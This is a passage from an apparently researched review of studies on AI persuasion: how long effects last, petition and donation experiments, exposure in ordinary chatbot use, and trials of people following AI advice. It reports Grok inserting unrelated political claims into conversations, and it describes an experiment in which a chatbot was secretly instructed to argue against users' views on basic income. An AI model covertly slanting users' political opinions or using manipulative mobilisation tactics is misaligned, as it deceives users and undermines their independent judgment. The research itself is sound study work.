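| Conversation, several hundred issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 to 4.6 | 42% |
| Written message, ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 50% |

A month after the conversation, opinions were still three or four points from where they would otherwise have been, which is a lot for a conversation of several minutes. But the advantage of conversation over a written message had shrunk from 2.9 points to about 0.1. The margin of error at one month is roughly two points, so a modest advantage could have survived. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that conversation is more persuasive than a written message, and their figures support this for the minutes afterward. For a campaign that wants to change minds a month before an election,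 a leaflet written by the same AI might do nearly as well.

Other follow-ups also found that most of the effect fades. News Central TV reports that a third of the American election effect remained after a month. It puts the British figure at about half, which is higher than the study's own 36% to 42% for conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders and found a lower figure. When researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, months after their conversations, 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, at least as large a share as for the humans. The longer gap may explain the lower figure, because these results show no sign that opinions stop drifting back after a month.

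A well-known earlier study had found a more lasting effect. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The journal has since published a notice about inconsistencies in how they screened participants and errors in their public data, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. The journal was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice.

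Each of these follow-ups concerns a single experiment, after which participants returned to their usual sources of information. They don't show whether a second or tenth conversation on the same subject would add to the effect of the first, or whether the effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides would cancel out.

### Which people move

People who disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved further than average, by 15.2 points in a typical conversation and 26.1 in the most persuasive ones. Part of the difference arises because a person who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, while a person who starts at 20 can rise by 80. In the open conversation about a basic income that Velez and colleagues tested, the chatbot also argued against people's starting views, and it moved them by about an eighth of the answer scale.

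Political side also mattered in the American comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 26.2% of opponents when it argued for the position closer to the Democrats', and 11.8% when it argued for the position closer to the Republicans'. The other three models showed the same imbalance. The models might argue better for liberal positions, or the difference might come from conservatives in general, the conservatives who join Prolific, or the two issues. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because each participant's own opinion determined which side the chatbot took. Predicting how national opinion would respond requires knowing which explanation is right.

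The makeup of the British sample seems to be less of a problem, because the relationship between model size and persuasion barely changed when Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their participants to match the census on age, sex and education. The more important limit, in their view, is that it "remains unclear" how far people "will voluntarily sustain cognitively demanding political discussions" with AI outside a survey. The most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and preliminary research suggests that these are also the hardest to bring about in ordinary life. Participants did talk for longer than their fee required, which the researchers read as a sign of interest, but they had already agreed to answer questions for money, and the survey had chosen the subject.

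## Whether conversations that change opinions also change actions

An attitude is what a person thinks about an issue, such as support for a ban on facial recognition. A stated intention is what they say they will do, and an observed act is something a researcher sees them do, such as signing a petition. The trials of persuasive conversations mostly measured attitudes, and the election trials also asked about voting intention.

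People affect society mainly through actions such as voting, writing letters, striking and donating, which put pressure on a government in a way that private opinions do not. Polls are a partial exception because politicians read them, but their effect is uncertain. *When Does Self Interest Motivate Political Engagement*, which tested appeals for an environmental organisation, notes that the link from surveyed opinion to policy "is not automatic" and that change is more likely when advocacy accompanies opinion.

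Effects on attitudes, intentions and actions can also differ. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomized experiments that compared AI with human communicators. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI matched humans in its effect on attitudes and behaviour but had less effect on intentions. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental behaviour, draws on newer research and similarly describes the effects of conversational AI as not "interchangeable across beliefs, intentions, and behavior".

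### Real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments to observe actions directly. They posted the results in April 2026, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in October. Each experiment used eight real petitions from British campaign groups, on subjects such as the voting system, the treatment of mother pigs and the ban on asylum seekers working. The design followed the earlier persuasion trials, except that participants discussed a randomly assigned petition and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale.

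After the second rating, the survey opened a window containing the real petition. People who wanted to sign entered their name and email address, which went straight to the petition's website. The researchers recorded whether each person signed but didn't store names or email addresses. This is much better evidence than asking people whether they would sign. Somebody could have typed a false name, but anyone who didn't want to sign could decline.

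Compared with an unrelated chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment, with 8,000 participants, also tested acts that required money or effort. People could donate any part of a bonus, randomly set between 50p and £4. They could also do a dull clicking task that earned the campaign group 3p per click, up to £3, and could redirect the money they raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The researchers call the effects on signing and donating sizeable.

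The second experiment, with 9,950 participants, compared eight strategies for the model to use, drawn from research on what gets people to act. One was to stir up empathy and outrage, and another was to help people plan when and where they would act. Three others were to tell people that they were the kind of person who acts on their values, to lead them from small commitments to larger ones, and to ask them to imagine regretting doing nothing. Two strategies were to supply information, either about the issue or about what one person's action achieves. The last let the model use any of these.

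Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report that all eight strategies got more people to act than the strategy that had been best at changing attitudes, and that the eight differed little from one another. The second experiment had no separate group for that older strategy, so the comparison is apparently with the first experiment, in which two of the petitions and several of the models were different. Those differences could explain part of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points.

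### Did the conversations that moved opinion most also produce the most signatures?

The researchers estimated how far each condition in the experiments moved opinion and how far it changed behaviour. The two estimates were barely correlated, at 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment (presumably the five models under each of three kinds of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. If changing people's minds were the main way to get them to act, the conditions that moved opinion more should also have changed behaviour more.

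The researchers say they found "no evidence of a correlation", which is weaker than saying there is none. The sample size for these correlations is the number of conditions, not the thousands of participants. By the standard formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two gives an estimate of 0.09 and an interval of −0.37 to 0.51. This makes a close match between opinion change and action unlikely, but a moderate relationship is still possible.

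Chance variation within each condition also pushes the correlation toward zero. The first experiment had roughly 430 people in each of its 15 conditions. If about half of them signed, each condition's signing rate would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. If the conditions' true effects on signing had a standard deviation of 2 points and correlated perfectly with their effects on opinion, the noise in signing alone would reduce the expected correlation from 1 to about 0.64. Noise in the opinion estimates would usually reduce it further. The second experiment had larger groups, but its strategies had such similar effects that there was little variation to explain.

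Correlations between conditions also don't show which individuals acted. The people whose minds changed most could still have been the most likely to sign, and on average the conversations raised both support and signing.

The results on information are more convincing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues planned in advance to compare the two information strategies with the other six. As in the earlier trials, providing information helped to change opinions, but they found no sign that it was better at getting people to act. The comparison involved about 2,000 people in one group and 6,000 in the other. If half of them signed, the margin of error on the difference in signing would be only about 2.5 points, so a large advantage from information would have shown up.

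### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Opinions changed most among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but signing rose most among people who had. The first effect is persuasion, which changes what people want, and the second is mobilization, which gets them to act on what they already want. Supporters' opinions changed less partly because, as in the earlier trials, they had less room to move up the scale. An opponent who moves from 2 to 4 out of 7 has changed their mind considerably but still has little reason to sign.

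Suppose two chatbots each talk to 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a petition. Chatbot A moves every opponent two points towards support, but only two extra people sign. Chatbot B changes nobody's opinion but gets 15 more supporters to sign. A trial of attitudes would find an average effect of one point for A and zero for B, but a campaign collecting signatures would do better with B.

A ranking of models by how much they change opinions may therefore differ from a ranking by how much they change actions. The persuasion graph in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots shifts in opinion, so it can't show whether models trained with more computation are also better at getting people to act. The petition experiments don't show that the two rankings differ, either. Comparing models' effects on action would take large samples. If about half of participants sign a petition, researchers would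 need roughly 4,400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in signing rates between two models.

Mobilization can also have effects that outlast the change in opinion. Most of the attitude change in the earlier trials disappeared within months, but a signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest the next day. So a campaign could increase pressure on a government without any lasting change in the polls.

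*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The conversations changed average belief substantially in both directions. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, and the conversations in favour had little. A prediction based on belief alone would have overestimated how much the second group would help to spread the theory. However, a mock post is closer to an intention than to an act, and people might behave differently with a real audience.

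### A contest with professional fundraisers

An overlapping team studied donations in part of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

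Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. Most of the difference between the two came from larger gifts. The share of people who donated was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13p more on average.

In a separate experiment in the same series, AI also changed more opinions than canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Trials that measure attitudes might therefore be enough to distinguish persuaders this different, even if they can't rank similar models or prompts by their effect on behaviour. One donation experiment is weak evidence for this, especially since it used a single model and required the canvassers to type, which is not how they usually work.

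The experiment also does not establish why people gave. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, such as arousing emotion and prompting people to plan, although the AI's instructions called for only one of them. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated every technique highly.

About four and a half months later, the team gave participants a new £1 and the same choice. The original conversations had raised money for the charity, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The estimated difference between the two was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p.

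### Cheap acts and paid attention

All of these acts required little of participants. *How digital design shapes political participation* calls petition signing the leading form of participation outside voting and notes that people can now sign as soon as they receive a request by email. The experiments made signing even easier by opening the petition on the participant's screen, and participants gave away only money that the study had just offered them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future research should test higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination, dieting or news consumption. A 20-point effect on signing is weak evidence that a chatbot could get people to join a campaign group or change their vote.

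Some people may also have signed to be obliging. The chatbot had just urged them to sign, and the study then gave them the form. Comparison with the control group can't remove this effect, because nobody had urged that group to sign anything. The donations are somewhat reassuring, since being obliging there meant giving up money, though only small sums.

Above all, these experiments paid people to have the conversation, which a campaign usually can't do. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of those it targeted replied (Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If conversations with that 1.7% had the full 19.7-point effect and the texts did nothing to anybody else, the share of all those texted who signed would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

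## How often persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

The voters who ignored that campaign's texts never had the conversation, so the chatbot had no chance to persuade them. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, by coming across it and giving it their attention, and then accept it. A survey experiment ensures the first step by paying participants to have the conversation, so it measures only the second.

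A message's average effect on a population can be estimated by multiplying the effect measured in a survey by the share of people who would receive the message in ordinary life. This works only if those people respond like the survey's participants, and they may not. Velez and colleagues, drawing partly on Zaller, point out that the people most likely to talk politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

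### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a supposed white genocide in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. A company could try something similar quietly, by instructing its chatbot to nudge millions of users toward a view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot to test how well such quiet nudging would work.

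Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled in the study. The study's chatbot could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and people who already used another AI system could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning trips, which gave them time to get used to the chatbot. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

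The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the active users to two groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation was already about a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without that instruction. Over the next eight weeks, everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

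Basic income was a favourable subject for the persuader. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few voters have a settled opinion, and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about money or work. On this platform, 1.8% of conversations involved economic problems and 4.5% involved everyday questions about money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The choice was also realistic, because people in the AI industry have shown interest in the policy as a response to job losses.

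At the end of the study, participants answered three questions about a basic income, had a short chat inside the survey and answered the questions again. For 632 people, one of the two groups that had used the ordinary chatbot, this chat was an open attempt to change their minds, much like the conversations in the earlier trials. The other participants had a chat about autumn instead.

Eight weeks of hidden argument by the chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On the question treated as a vote, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 0.034 effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers preregistered a test only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued.

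Weekly surveys showed no sign that opinion drifted further over time. The seven estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none differed clearly from zero. But each had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04, about as large as the final effect, so the surveys could have missed slow growth of that size.

### How many people met the argument

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone assigned to the slanted chatbot to come across its argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily summary on every participant's home screen, along with suggested conversations about money and the economy. By the end, 60% had had at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken 11 weeks longer.

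The slanted chatbot mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of its conversations, and its users averaged 65 conversations each. If the mentions had been spread randomly, about 90% of users would have seen at least one (1 − 0.966^65). Only 60% did, because some people often talked about money, which gave the chatbot more chances to mention the policy, and others hardly ever did. Any count of political conversations has the same limitation, since it doesn't show how many people had them.

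### Why the gap was tenfold

Limited exposure explains part of the difference between 0.034 and 0.36. The 60% includes conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income but hedged, so Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people to whom it had clearly argued its assigned side at least once. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the slanted chatbot raised that share by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by 0.51 gives the complier effect, which the researchers estimated at 0.068 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

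| Case | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone has one open conversation (measured) | 0.36 |
| Only 51% have one (calculated) | 0.18 |
| Slanted chatbot, people who met its argument (estimated) | 0.068 |
| Slanted chatbot, everyone assigned to it (measured) | 0.034 |

The average effect of the passing remarks was about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, mostly because the remarks had a weaker effect on the people who saw them. Limited exposure alone would have reduced the effect from 0.36 to about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51), a factor of about 2. The weaker effect on people who were exposed accounts for the remaining factor of about 5 (0.36/0.068). If a company had shown the remarks to every user, the average effect would have doubled but would still have been less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

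The people who saw the argument also saw less of it. When the slanted chatbot brought up a basic income, the sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. These people saw the argument in about 2.7 conversations on average, or nearly 150 words in total. If persuasion rose in proportion to words, that would have moved them by about 0.25. The observed effect was 0.068, closer to the 0.09 expected from a single conversation. Length therefore can't fully explain the smaller effect, unless a few passing sentences persuade much less than the same number of words in a sustained argument. That seems plausible, because somebody asking for help with a household budget has little reason to stop and think about welfare policy.

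Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the slanted chatbot's remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. The effect of assignment was 0.099 among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had done so in the last week. This is only a hint that the effect faded, because these groups may differ from other users in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds.

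Velez and colleagues had planned to survey participants again four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but they cancelled the survey because the covert effect was so small. In the British trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded as much, it would have fallen to about 0.14, roughly four times the covert effect instead of ten. Four times may be the fairer comparison for a company that could keep slanting its chatbot until election day.

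The researchers also checked whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, yet the two groups' opinions moved about equally. This is weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because the groups differed by only about one conversation. If 2.7 conversations moved people by 0.068, one more would add about 0.025, and the margin of error on the comparison is roughly three times that.

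An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't what made the argument weak. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to about half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to be balanced with the rest. The slant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, by the end of the study. The subject was different and the instruction was much less restrained, so 0.17 isn't strictly comparable with 0.068, but the test shows that a hidden slant can work while people are discussing the subject it concerns.

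### What a company would give up

People who had used the slanted chatbot were more likely to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11). All four differences are borderline significant once the researchers correct for the number of questions they asked. The loss of goodwill, if real, was about three times as large as the shift in opinion from the slant.

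These users trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did, and they didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks. But the researchers were paying people to keep using this chatbot, so the result is weak evidence that a company with competitors would keep its users.

Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn on whether it was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their minds. The deterrent for a company would therefore be the risk of losing customers or attracting regulators, which grows the more its chatbot argues. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect even a subtle slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

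### Reasons the estimate could be too high or too low

A real attempt at covert persuasion might be less effective than the one in this study, because the researchers chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered them toward economics. A company trying to change people's views on abortion would have far fewer chances to do so, and those views would be much firmer.

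A chatbot outside the experiment might also be more persuasive. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't train their models to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training could increase a chatbot's effect. A chatbot that drew on slanted sources might also have more influence than one that slips in a sentence of its own. Participants had used this chatbot for only a month when the experiment began, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

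The average shift of 0.034 also combines shifts in both directions, because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. It moved opponents of a basic income by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022, perhaps because it raised the policy more often when arguing in favour. A company would presumably push everyone the same way, since opposing shifts would largely cancel out.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters enrolled, and those assigned to groups were more Democratic than registered voters in the three states (52% compared with 39%). They may still resemble the public more closely than a paid panel does. Before the launch, the researchers tested open conversations about a basic income with paid participants on Prolific, and the two models they planned to use moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Among the voters recruited by email, they later found a much smaller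 effect of 0.36. Differences between the two set-ups could explain some of the gap, but panel members may also be unusually easy to persuade.

### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign that argues openly still has to find people willing to talk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that would cost. Three of the same researchers later compared newer chatbots with advertisements. In the 2025 paper's two survey experiments, which included 10,417 people, chatbots did about as well as videos of human advocates. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later. The cost estimates assume this lasting effect of 5 points, or one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations.

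The researchers tried two ways of recruiting people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, one of which offered $1 for talking to the chatbot. They also worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, and compared all three methods with unskippable video advertisements on YouTube. The table includes a second YouTube estimate based on a different assumption.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
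|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, 1% of the survey effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, 14% survives | $0.05 | 0.7 | about $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid $1, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuasion at $100 for advertisements and $48 to $74 for chatbots. The comparison depends almost entirely on their assumption that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where viewers can look away. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For chatbots, however, they assumed that the whole survey effect would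 survive. At these prices, advertising becomes cheaper than any of the chatbot methods if just over 2% of its effect survives.

The chatbot figures also rest on other favorable assumptions. The $53 estimate includes anyone who typed even one message, and counting only people who typed at least two raises it to about $73. People from Prolific also engaged more readily with the chatbot than people from Meta did, so the survey effect may not carry over to a wider audience.

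Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, nevertheless cites these estimates when he describes persuasion with AI as "at least in theory, dirt cheap". The words "in theory" matter because a low price per voter is of limited use to a campaign that can't win over many voters at that price. Prolific has around 110,000 active members in the United States, so talking to every one of them would win over about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) typed two messages or more. Chen and colleagues calculate that the advertisement would win over 57,000 people if it reached 130 million adults and the same share responded.

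A more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost of persuading each voter, but it wouldn't make people more willing to talk to it. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, centres his argument on this point. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

### When voters bring up politics themselves

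Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) measures how often people ask a chatbot about elections unprompted, using 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked whom or what to vote for. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

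*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis published by the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations in data Anthropic released for April and May, about the same share as home furnishing. This figure is presumably so far below 5.75% because it counts only conversations mainly about politics. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. Free Systems projected that politics would reach about 0.7% of conversations around the November election, extrapolating from Oregon, which had the highest turnout of the May primaries.

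The increase on Election Day was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app that day were about elections or voting, around ten times the September share. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the figure covers one day rather than a month and the two organisations define politics differently. But a September count is a poor guide to usage on the days when many voters are making up their minds.

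Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. In lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Both of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it, are easy here, because the voter has asked for the answer and will probably read it, and few people have firm views about an unfamiliar judge.

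A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis similarly argues that people tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought may change their minds more than one a researcher shows them. Velez and colleagues expect the opposite, since people who raise politics tend to have opinions that are hard to shift. Both could be right, because the same engaged voter may have made up her mind about the governor long ago and know nothing about the candidates for county judge. A small slant in a chatbot's answers, intended or not, would be most likely to sway voters in a race like the one for judge.

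### Whether exposure will grow

Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology and there is no evidence of it working. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected chatbots to swing the 2026 elections, but it doesn't rule out effects as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured. A one-point shift among one chatbot's users could decide a close race, yet it would be almost impossible to detect in the result.

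*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a more cautious version of the same conclusion, that AI "(probably)" doesn't out-persuade professionals in the world at large. Linch also defines persuasion more broadly than the trials do, to include capturing attention and building relationships. AI systems could get better at capturing attention, but a trial that pays people to talk can't show whether they have.

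CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns now use AI to text voters, to gather more people's opinions and in some cases to change them. One such campaign reported a 1.7% reply rate, which is not much better than the response to the Meta advertisement. Voters' own habits may change exposure more than these texts do, as people ask chatbots more of their everyday questions and come to trust the answers.

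More exposure to passing remarks would have little effect, because even the people who encountered the slanted chatbot's argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. Sustained political conversations could have a much larger effect. If one open conversation moves a person by 0.36 standard deviations, then one conversation each with just under a tenth of voters, with the chatbot always arguing for the same side, would match the average effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion on everyone.

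## When people follow AI advice

Reliance means acting on what an AI system says or does instead of on one's own judgment or another person's. For example, a voter relies on a chatbot when she asks it to help her choose a county judge and then votes as it suggests.

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that reliance does not always reflect trust, because people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. Use is broader than reliance. Someone who asks a chatbot for three suggestions and rejects them all has used it without relying on it. Emotional dependence is an ongoing desire for contact with the system, and a person can have it without ever taking the system's advice.

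Over-reliance is relying on a system when it is wrong, or giving it a task it shouldn't be given. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from overdependence, a habit of letting AI do things people could do themselves. This habit can form even if the AI never makes a mistake, so it is closer than over-reliance to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

### Why over-reliance needs a right answer

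To identify over-reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have done alone and whether the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the person's first answer is right, the AI's advice is wrong, and the person switches. If the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

In a hypothetical example, a person answers 100 two-option questions and gets 50 right. An AI gets 90 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

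| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Questions | What following the advice would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Can't tell, because the answer stays the same |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | 45 | Correct reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Can't tell, because the answer stays the same |

Someone who always follows this AI will over-rely on it five times but still raise their score from 50 to 90. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) would describe this person as merely complying, because appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad. Counting how often people follow advice doesn't measure whether they are making that distinction.

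In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn to tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether this record affected how persuasive the AI was.

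When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no clear difference.

Participants had little chance of catching a mistake on their own because the questions were unusually hard. A separate group of students had averaged 47% on them, about the same as guessing. People are probably better at judging advice on subjects they know, but they often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and nobody shows them the correct answer afterwards.

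Personal advice often has no correct answer for researchers to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, and calling it over-reliance when a person relies on the AI and doesn't achieve what they wanted. This is more practical, but sensible advice sometimes turns out badly. If a chatbot tells someone to leave a job and she does, it may take years to find out whether that was a mistake, and even then nobody knows how staying would have gone.

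### The AISI advice trial

The UK AI Security Institute ran the largest of these advice trials in July 2025 and reported it that November in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 participants through Prolific to resemble the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about their situation, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

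The trial randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight combined three choices about the chatbot's instructions: whether they emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and survey answers. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked about a hobby or interest instead of their chosen topic. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

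Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had. In the control group, 59.5% said the same.

The control figure is high partly because GPT-4o gives advice whatever the subject. In the hobby conversations it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and many people may really have tried a board game or recipe it recommended. But people can also easily say they followed advice when they didn't. Luettgau and colleagues caution that some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

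The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't solve this problem, because they received different advice. Trying a recipe is easier than confronting a manager, and people may be more eager to report that they dealt with a health problem than that they took up sketching. The difference shows that people report following personal advice more often than hobby advice, but not how many of them did something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

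Suppose a chatbot advises a participant to see her doctor about a sore knee, and she goes. She may have already planned to. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers could randomly vary whether the chatbot recommends a doctor's visit and later ask everyone whether they went. If 40% of those who got the recommendation went, compared with 30% of the others, the advice would have raised the rate by ten percentage points. If the researchers only asked the first group whether they had followed the advice, they would report 40%.

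### Personal details, serious problems and well-being

The effect of personal information is easier to interpret, because Luettgau and colleagues randomized whether the AI had access to it among people who were all discussing personal issues. Access raised the share of participants who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for this increase runs from about 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the effect could be close to zero. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for specific actions had a clear effect.

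Most participants said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high. Reported advice-following was highest for problems of intermediate severity, as measured by combining participants' own ratings with an AI model's, but it was still 62% for the most severe problems. An AI model also rated the stakes of the main piece of advice, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Participants reported following low-stakes and high-stakes advice at similar rates, and the rate stayed above 60% even for the advice with the highest stakes.

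Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, and they call for developers to provide safeguards instead of relying on users' discretion. Their conclusion about users goes further than the results. The researchers didn't randomize severity or stakes, and advice about a serious problem may be worth following, especially if the advice is to see a professional. The trial also included very little bad advice. A filter checked every message before the participant saw it, and only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Testing whether people are too ready to follow high-stakes advice would require giving them some advice they ought to reject, which would be hard to justify ethically.

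The trial also measured well-being, using a score that combined ten sets of questions on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared (estimate −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). The share of people whose anxiety or depression had clearly worsened was about 6–8% in every condition.

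People who followed the advice reported feeling better, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion improves mood, or people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and start to feel better. The paper's title includes the claim that the advice "does not improve their well-being", but the trial supports this only in comparison with a chat about hobbies. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did.

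### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

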